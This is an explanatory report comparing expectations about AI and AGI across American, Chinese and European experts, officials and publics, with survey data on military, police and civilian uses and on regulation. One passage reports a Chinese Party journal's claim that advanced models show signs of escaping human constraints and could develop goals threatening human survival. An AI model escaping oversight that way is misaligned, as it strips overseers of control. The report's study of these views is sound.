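In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. An Anthropic engineer and a bank clerk who each think AI will do half their work would tend to expect similar unemployment. The two groups disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how a given level of capability would affect jobs.

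*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes what these beliefs imply for the economy. When the researchers entered people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's 17.1%. Even the lower figure is above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. Either ordinary Americans hold bolder beliefs than they realize or, quite possibly, the model turns modest beliefs into high growth. American workers said on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, but their employers may not have reorganized work around it by then.

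Experts outside the companies expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and gave 2050 as the middle date if it does come, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster's middle date was 2047.

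These dates are closer to the views of Anthropic's staff than they look, because the panel used a very demanding definition of AGI. A system qualifies only if it can outperform nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

The panel may also have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, so most of the progress that experts expected by the end of the year had happened by early May. The famous mathematical results followed in the autumn.

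The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a seven, electricity is an eight, agriculture is a nine and the rise of humans is a ten. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of being an eight, about as important as electricity, and a 35% chance of being a nine or ten.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
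| **Average expected importance of AI by 2040 (out of 10)** | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| **Year when AI will succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks (median)** | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| **Expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years (%)** | 58 | 70 | 42 |
| **Expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships (%)** | 68 | 51 | 67 |

The experts expect AI to bring a larger change than the public does, and they are more positive about it. American unease about AI therefore can't simply come from understanding how powerful it will be, because then the experts would be the most uneasy.

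Pew Research Center found an even wider gap when it compared AI experts with other American adults. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs, 69% and 21% about the economy, and 84% and 44% about medical care. Yet 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. So at least 12% of the experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs even though they expected fewer of them, perhaps because they were thinking about how AI would change the way people work.

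Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that many Americans worry that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. Better forecasts of what AI can do would not remove either worry.

### How the expectation of AGI reached Washington

American politicians first heard AI described as a race against China, and later as a race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces both ideas through testimony, essays, lobbying documents and interviews. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended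 tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips.

ChatGPT came out the next month, and the idea spread among senior officials that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could reverse. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that a group of allied countries should build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals the chips to do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read essay that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

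Some of this was salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued for billions of dollars of public money in response. One official concluded that it was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules. But people who profit from a claim may also believe it. Anthropic's employees had little to gain by exaggerating in a questionnaire, and nine in ten of those who answered expect very capable AI by 2030.

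President Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but disagreed about where it ends. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had effectively been proved wrong by events. For David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, winning meant that the world runs on American technology, an aim that makes sense even if AI is a normal technology. By the autumn of 2026, the talk had shifted back towards reaching superintelligence first. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, sums up American thinking as the belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators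 60 days to define it. The order is weak evidence of what Trump expects because it concerns vocabulary, and by November he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin argues against the idea of a decisive advantage. He says AI improves continuously, so there is no threshold that would secure one, and rivals copy each advance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Graylin estimates that the best American models are two to three months ahead of Chinese ones, while VandeHei, citing most experts, puts the lead at about half a year. Armed forces may not be able to use such a short lead, since the American military can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work.

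This argument is persuasive if AI advances at a fairly steady pace. But people who believe in a decisive advantage usually expect recursive self-improvement, in which case three months could bring more progress than the previous three years. Graylin also compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this analogy, America is hunting the stag of superintelligence alone and risks getting nothing, while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone, which believers in the race deny.

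### China's AI Plus policy

China's main AI policy, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus or AI+, explains how the national government wants to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumption, everyday life, public administration and international cooperation. The government wants farmers to use drones and smart machinery, schools to try virtual teachers, and clinics to use AI to help with diagnosis. It also sees a large role for AI in comforting lonely people and looking after old people.

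China's policy targets 70% adoption of AI agents and a "new generation" of smart devices, including phones, computers, cars and watches, by 2027, and 90% by 2030. This is narrower than VandeHei's description of the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Depending on how officials count, China could get a long way towards 90% as people replace their old phones, even if its factories and hospitals hardly changed.

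The State Council also expects AI to bring "revolutionary leaps" in production and wants China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison but expect AI to spread over decades, while Chinese planners wanted 70% adoption within about two years. The planners seem to believe that a determined state can shorten the slow stage in which people and organizations adapt.

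China's elites also have practical reasons to hurry. The country's population is ageing and shrinking, and youth unemployment stands at 19%, according to VandeHei. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Jobs are a weak point in this approach, since AI that makes up for a shrinking workforce may also keep young people out of work. Under AI Plus, officials must assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

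Not every Chinese scholar expects the policy to pay off. ChinaTechNews summarizes an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that AI's productivity gains have so far stayed with software developers and data centre operators. Jiang also cites Polanyi's paradox, that people know how to do many things they can't put into words. On this view, today's models can take over repetitive work that can be written down as rules, but they can't replace a mechanic's feel for an engine. Jiang mainly criticizes American spending on AI, but the argument applies equally to a plan to put AI into every industry.

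### Does China also pursue AGI?

Writers who study China disagree about whether its leaders also want AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it.

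AI Plus never mentions AGI. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who discussed the policy at Davos, said this doesn't mean that the government fails to see AGI's importance, only that it puts more emphasis on spreading AI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. (Gong also said that the policy doesn't mention chips, but it does call for breakthroughs in AI chips.)

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite, and its best evidence is local. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" to AGI and to pool computing power for research. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another project, announced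 in 2021 by a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone. Its immediate aim was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry and commerce.

How much these programmes prove depends partly on translation. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a contest that sounds like a step towards replacing human minds could also be read as a contest in applying general-purpose AI, much like an ordinary trade fair. The Jamestown Foundation reads the term as AGI and traces that goal to the national plan of 2017. It also treats AI Plus as a plan for AGI because the policy emphasises agents and large models, but a government can want those technologies without wanting a machine that matches people at nearly everything.

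China's national wording on artificial general intelligence (AGI) has become more explicit over time. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, stressed the development of general AI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan of March 2026 the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The plan mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, but it covers AGI in half a sentence, which encourages people to "explore" ways of developing it. One participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* thought such a brief mention in a 140-page document showed that the planners probably didn't understand what AGI would mean.

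China's spending is better evidence of whether it is pursuing AGI than the words its elites use. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no coordinated attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending doesn't show a lack of interest in AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on ever larger models.

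China's leaders may not see AI as an ordinary technology like electricity. Rebecca Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet* argues that for the Party leadership AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". Restricting exports of the best Chinese models would suggest that the leaders hold this view, since governments rarely restrict exports of something they see as an ordinary tool. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), by Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, covers a conference in Shanghai and notes that Chinese lab leaders felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

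Chinese AI companies' expectations are clearer. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, so Wu may be unusual. Chinese executives need investors as much as American ones do, so their statements warrant the same skepticism as Altman's.

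Scientists in China are more divided over how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. An older survey suggests that Chinese scientists are not sceptical of AGI by tradition. In the 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. These answers are far too old to describe current opinion.

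On balance, the leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the national government supports some research towards it but focuses its policy on using AI. AGI gets only half a sentence in a five-year plan, which does not amount to a massive state programme to build it.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

In September 2026 VandeHei wrote that China isn't very worried about rogue AI that could end humanity, and that the regime worries mainly about AI turning against it. Chen Yixin, the head of China's intelligence service, had just warned that AI could be used to wage "cognitive warfare" against the country.

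This looked incomplete two months later, when *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, published an article on the risks of AI. A summary on its website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does the global governance of AI face?"), says the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

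The risk to human survival is still only a small part of the article. It comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and is followed by a complaint that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models. All these problems are presented as reasons for countries to govern AI together, which China's government has long wanted. Some readers also take the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning may be sincere, but it is not yet policy, and the journal doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

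President Xi's own language is milder. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* ("Let AI keep improving the well-being of all humanity and advancing civilization"; 新华社, 2026) is a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua on a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July. According to the commentary, AI should be an engine of growth and a "trusted tool" that stays safe and under control. Xinhua also asks how people should live with machines once they begin to think, which does not quite fit the description of AI as a tool.

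Chinese scientists were warning about loss of control well before *Qiushi* published such a warning. Yao was a co-author, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, of a 2024 article in *Science* that listed an irreversible loss of human control among the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2026 the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the 2021 survey on strong AI and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The authorities delete much criticism of AI, but they apparently allow discussion of loss of control.

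The students who may one day replace these officials and scientists were less worried about AI, at least in 2024. In Corvino and Li's survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35% supported it. In American polls a year earlier, 51% to 61% of adults supported a pause. Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could threaten the human race, so at least 18% of them supported a pause without having that worry.

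Corvino and Li recruited the students through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them small sums. Forum users may not be typical even of these two universities. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat ID to be paid, which may have discouraged frank answers about politics. The researchers also had to replace "transformative AI" with "frontier AI", because the original term doesn't translate literally into Chinese. There seems to be no newer survey of this kind, and no comparable survey of Chinese officials or company staff.

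### European governments

The evidence for Europe comes from speeches and strategies. The boldest forecast was a remark by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, at a conference on the European Union's budget in May 2025. She said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the statement, which they saw as repeating marketing claims by American technology companies.

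AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so for that kind of reasoning von der Leyen's forecast has proved more accurate than its critics expected. But "human reasoning" is vague, and she was explaining why a seven-year budget must leave room for surprises, so it would be a mistake to treat the remark as the Commission's considered view of AGI.

The Commission's strategies are mostly about competitiveness and sovereignty, meaning the ability to manage without American or Chinese suppliers. In April 2025 it announced plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. In its Apply AI strategy, published that October, it urged companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. The European Union also wants three-quarters of its companies to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. These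 plans have more in common with AI Plus than with the talk of superintelligence in Washington, although the EU has far less power than the Chinese government to make anyone comply.

National leaders have used similar language. Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, appeared together at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. A government might want its own data centres because it expects AGI, or because it doesn't want to depend on a foreign company for its tax records. The strategies are compatible with either reason, and finding out which is more common would require a survey of European officials.

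### Does the public believe in a race?

Americans have heard of an AI race, but most don't treat winning it as an overriding priority. In June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, about a third said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% against 26%).

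In the same survey, only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% said China was more advanced, 18% considered them equal and 33% weren't sure. If most Americans believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world, we might expect more alarm about China's position. But Pew asked about AI in general, so its figures don't show what people would say about a race to AGI.

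The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of the 15 countries in Public First's poll, including Britain, France and Canada, a clear majority believed China was ahead in AI. American opinion may be similar, since three-quarters of the Americans who named one of the two countries to Pew named China. Experts, however, mostly think the best American models are still ahead. News about cheap Chinese models may have impressed the public, or people may be counting robots and driverless taxis as well as chatbots.

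People who believe China is ahead don't necessarily want its products. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, and were sharply divided over Chinese models. More than three-quarters said it was important to keep their data in their own country. European leaders could cite this in support of digital sovereignty, but it is easy to agree in a survey, and most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

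Neither poll shows whether people in China see AI as a race with the United States. The nearest evidence is that 61% of the students in 2024 disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, while 26% agreed. Corvino and Li point out that the majority's view is also the Chinese government's position.

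## Which uses of AI do people accept, and what rules do they want?

People who think AI is good for society also tend to accept particular uses of it, including military ones. But a country's general attitude to AI is a poorer guide to what its people will accept. Publics that disagree strongly about AI rank its military uses in a similar order. Chinese and American people differ widely on the benefits of AI, but they are almost equally in favour of making companies disclose that they use it.

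### Military uses

*Beyond Killer Robots* reports the fullest comparison of particular uses, a survey of 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. Ipsos conducted it in early 2026 for Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

In three of the scenarios, AI has no direct part in killing. It finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends safe evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, it identifies possible targets for air strikes, suggests ways to attack during combat, or runs a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Within each set, the researchers intended each scenario to give AI a larger share of the decision than the one before. The table gives average ratings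 for all six uses together and for four of them.

| | All six uses | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Attack suggestions | Destroying units autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 5.39 | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| **Taiwan** | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| **Spain** | 5.15 | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| **Italy** | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| **France** | 4.97 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
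| **United States** | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| **Germany** | 4.83 | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| **Finland** | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| **Britain** | 4.61 | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The autonomous weapon ranked last in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. Countries also differed most on this use. Their averages for it spanned more than a point, compared with half a point or less for satellite images.

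These ratings are surprisingly high, because the same people strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Agreement averaged between 6.05 and 6.17 out of 7 in the United States and the six European countries, 5.71 in Taiwan and 5.49 in China. Spaniards, for example, averaged 6.09 on this principle but gave 4.87 to a weapon that seems to violate it. Some respondents may have pictured a system that shoots down missiles or drones, since the scenario describes a *defence* system and "units" rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

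The survey is less informative about attitudes to human control than its design suggests, because only the last scenario states that no human intervenes, and it is also the only one in which the AI itself destroys anything. Respondents might rate it low for either reason. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to describe the same weapon twice, once with an officer who approves each shot and once without.

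Many Europeans also gave no opinion. In France, 28.5% of the answers about the six uses were "cannot assess", compared with 6.6% in China. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the uses tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to lethal autonomy. In France, 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous weapon, giving it an average of 4.42. If the other 326 had given it an average of 3, the French average would have been about 3.96, just below the middle of the scale. The averages therefore probably overstate acceptance a little in Europe and hardly at all in China.

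### Do general attitudes predict support?

The researchers measured general attitudes with four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks. The benefits were economic growth, better government planning, better communication between parties and voters, and help with threats to humanity's existence. They then estimated how support for military AI varies with these attitudes, controlling for other factors such as age and education.

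Belief in AI's benefits was by far the best predictor of support for military AI, with each extra point on the benefits scale associated with 0.45 points more support. Two otherwise similar people who are two points apart on benefits would differ by 0.9 points in their support, more than the gap between the Chinese and British averages. Willingness to use military force was the second-best predictor, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons had almost no relationship with support for the six uses as a whole. It predicted lower ratings of the autonomous weapon itself, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor of those ratings.

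People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more in favour of military AI (0.10 points), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents fear AI and therefore want their own army to have it before an enemy does. People who consider AI powerful may also rate both its benefits and its dangers highly. Or some people may give high ratings to most statements. Chinese respondents, for instance, were the most convinced that AI helps parties communicate with voters, although no party competes with the Communist Party for power in China. But even if this habit explains the whole 0.10 for risks and inflates the 0.45 for benefits by as much, most of the 0.45 remains.

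The survey by Jungherr and colleagues links opinions about AI's benefits to opinions about military AI. They conclude that everyday experience of AI shapes opinion of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. But none of the survey's four statements about benefits concerns everyday use, so it doesn't show whether using AI in daily life changes people's views of military AI.

Attitudes also predict differences between individuals better than they predict differences between countries. Only about 5% of the variation in support lies between countries, so two random Germans will usually differ more than the average German and the average American do. Comparing people with similar attitudes removes about half of the variation between countries. China's lead over the United States fits the general rule well. Chinese respondents rated AI's benefits 0.69 points higher, which by itself would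 imply about 0.3 points more support for military AI, and the actual gap was 0.51.

Britons supported military AI least, even though they saw more benefits in AI than Germans or Finns did and were more willing than either to use military force. Italians were the least willing of the nine publics to use force but accepted military AI more readily than Americans did. National security concerns may account for some of these differences. In Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were a little more supportive of military AI, and in Britain and the United States, so were people who trusted the United States.

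### Policing

The same survey covered six police uses of AI: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring public spaces, searching through evidence, identifying suspects by combining data, and predicting crime. Jungherr's *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* ranks the countries by average support for these uses. China is again first, followed by Taiwan and Spain. Germany is fourth, and the United States is last, just below Britain.

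The Chinese result is more open to doubt than most, because criticizing the police in China is riskier than criticizing a chatbot. A professor there lost her social media account after objecting to state surveillance, and respondents may well know of such cases. But support was second highest in Taiwan, where people can criticize the police freely, so fear alone is unlikely to explain the high support in China.

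Germans are less favourable than Americans to military AI but more favourable to police AI, so a single national attitude to AI can't explain both results. Jungherr found that trust in institutions, concerns about security and belief in AI's benefits all influence support for police AI. If Americans trust their police less than Germans do, that might explain why the order reverses for police AI. Jungherr also argues that views on police AI are "not just privacy attitudes in disguise". This may be true, but the statistical model behind the presentation includes no measure of how much people care about privacy, so it can't test the claim.

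Jungherr adds an index of "technology centrality", which measures how strongly people believe that technology decides a country's wealth, influence and security. Germans score in the middle of the nine publics. Jungherr suggests that their relatively weak belief in technology's importance makes them less supportive of state uses of AI and puts less pressure on their politicians to promote technology. This explanation fits the military uses, for which German support is third-lowest, but not the police uses, for which it is fourth-highest.

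A country can rank low among the nine even if most of its people don't object. *AI+Policing National Citizen Consultation* (2025), by CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, reports on an online survey of 10,114 people across the United Kingdom, some as young as 14. In the survey, 61.3% supported police use of AI and 64% thought it made the police more capable, while 12.4% thought it undermined them. Respondents also wanted strong oversight and accountability, according to the university's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025). Much of the British support may depend on whether these are in place.

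### Medicine and companionship

Support for civilian uses varies at least as much. GovAI's review of earlier research, *What does the public think about AI?*, concludes that people judge an application partly by whether the task seems suitable for a machine. It also finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it in general but can be more worried about certain uses.

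Medicine is the civilian use of AI on which publics agree most. Even in Britain, where people think AI has been very bad for job security, more people see a positive than a negative effect on healthcare. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, majorities were excited about AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, tutoring, cybersecurity and helping small businesses. Google paid for the survey, and people who are excited about AI in diagnosis may not want a program to diagnose them without a doctor.

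People are more divided over using AI for companionship. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 52% of respondents worldwide were at least somewhat excited about this use, compared with 42% of Americans. The American figure is higher than one might expect from a public so uneasy about AI. It is slightly above the share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, although respondents only had to be somewhat excited to be counted.

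### What Germans and Americans want from AI services

People can accept a use of AI and still care a great deal about how the system behaves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, studied preferences for moderation, meaning the ways in which developers restrict or adjust what an AI system produces. In March 2024 they asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 to 7:

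| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate and reliable results** | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| **Safeguards against illegal, dangerous or harmful content** | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| **Efforts to reduce bias between groups** | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| **Promotion of positive social values** | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Both publics put accuracy and safety first and the promotion of social values last. Developers therefore have less public support for using AI to improve society's values than for stopping it from making things up or explaining how to build a weapon. Women rated the importance of safety about half a point higher than men did on average, and this difference was larger in the United States.

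Americans rated every criterion higher than Germans did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute this to Americans being more involved with AI and therefore more aware of what can go wrong. A simpler explanation may be that 26.8% of the German respondents never used AI, compared with 10.8% of the Americans, and people who never choose an AI service have little reason to care about the criteria for choosing one. The study's results fit this explanation, since Germans with little experience of AI gave much lower ratings than regular users did, and the gap between the two countries was smaller among regular users. The low German scores are therefore poor evidence that Germans want weaker safeguards.

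The samples may also have widened the gap. The Americans came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research studies, and the Germans from a different commercial panel. People on Prolific spend a lot of time answering questions online and could easily be more familiar with AI than the average American.

In both countries, strong supporters of free speech attached more importance to preventing harmful content. In earlier research on social media, by contrast, people concerned about free speech often opposed moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people don't think of a chatbot's output as somebody's speech, so they don't see restricting it as censorship.

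### Disclosure

People in China and the United States agree most closely on disclosure. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, 86% of Chinese respondents and 82% of Americans agreed that companies should have to disclose when their products and services use AI. The two groups differed by four points on this question, compared with 47 points on whether such products do more good than harm.

The support for disclosure can't be explained much by people's habit of agreeing with survey statements, since those who agree with everything would also have agreed with other statements about AI. If we exclude the 38% of Americans who agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, at least 71% of the rest favour disclosure. If we exclude the 40% of Chinese respondents who said AI made them nervous, at least 77% of the rest do.

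People in Europe seem to agree. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey of 9,869 adults in France, Germany, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Across the seven countries, 86% said brands should disclose when they have used generative AI to create content. This demand is narrower than the one in the Ipsos survey, because it covers an advertisement made with AI but not, for example, a bank's use of AI to assess loans.

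Disclosure is popular partly because people can want it for opposite reasons. A Chinese parent might check the label to find the camera with the most advanced AI, while an American parent might check it to find a toy without AI. The survey question also doesn't mention any inconvenience. People might be less keen on disclosure if they had to click through a notice every time an app used AI, as they do with website cookies, and a better question would mention a drawback of this kind.

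### More regulation or less?

More Americans worry that the federal government will regulate AI too little than too much. According to Stanford HAI, 41% said federal rules would not go far enough, 27% said they would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Too little regulation was the more common worry in all 50 states, including those that usually vote for politicians who oppose regulating business.

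In the survey that Google commissioned across 21 countries, respondents had to choose between encouraging scientific advances through AI innovation, which 58% preferred, and using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect, which 41% preferred. Someone who wants strict safety tests for medical AI but doesn't want to protect taxi companies could reasonably choose innovation. The result suggests that most people don't want regulation whose main purpose is to shield existing businesses from competition. It is weak evidence of what they think about rules to protect patients, children or voters.

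The two results are also compatible because people can want AI to advance science and still want stricter rules than their government is likely to pass. In the American survey, respondents judged the rules they expected, so someone who expected almost none could answer "not far enough" while wanting only modest rules.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Americans want more regulation of AI, but many don't trust their government to provide it. In the Ipsos survey, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans and people who lean Republican (54%) than among Democrats and people who lean Democratic (36%).

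Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

Americans are about as likely to trust the EU on AI (43%) as to trust their own country, and fewer distrust the EU (40%) than distrust the United States. Only 13% trust China. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trust the EU on AI, compared with about four in ten in Italy and Greece. Much of the disagreement within European countries is political. Among supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, 43% trust the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In most European countries in the survey, people on the right are also more likely than people on the left to trust the United States.

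These answers may have little to do with AI. Few people have probably compared the American, Chinese and EU rules, and their answers closely follow their general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Younger people tend to like China more, and they also trust it more on AI. In Spain, 54% of people under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

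If general reputation matters this much, the United States could lose its lead over China without any change in the rules. The survey for *Beyond Killer Robots*, conducted about a year after Pew's, asked how responsibly each country behaves in the world. Germans gave the United States 2.61 out of 7 and China 2.59, while Italians and Spaniards trusted China more than the United States. The question didn't mention AI, and nobody has yet repeated Pew's question to see whether trust on AI has changed in the same way.

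People who are enthusiastic about AI also tend to trust its regulators more. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. A new law may therefore do little to reassure the people who are most worried about AI.

### What does the Chinese public want regulated?

Pew didn't survey China, and there is much less evidence on the rules Chinese people want for AI than on how they feel about it. Their clearest demand is for disclosure. This is consistent with the study of ethical priorities in four countries, in which Chinese participants seemed to value fairness and transparency most, and cared less about privacy than Germans or Australians did.

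The nine-country survey covered four risks of AI. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that unchecked development of AI could threaten humanity's existence (4.89 out of 7), ahead of mass unemployment (4.67), the manipulation of voters (4.55) and losing control over their lives (4.20). Americans were more worried about all four but also put unchecked development first (5.59), as did people in five of the other seven countries. Agreeing that *unchecked* AI could be dangerous is close to agreeing that somebody should check it, but it doesn't imply support for any particular rule.

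Germany and Italy were the exceptions, and the German result may come from the translation. The German questionnaire says that uncontrolled development *will* be a threat to humanity's existence, and fewer people will agree with that than with the other versions, which say that it could or may be one.

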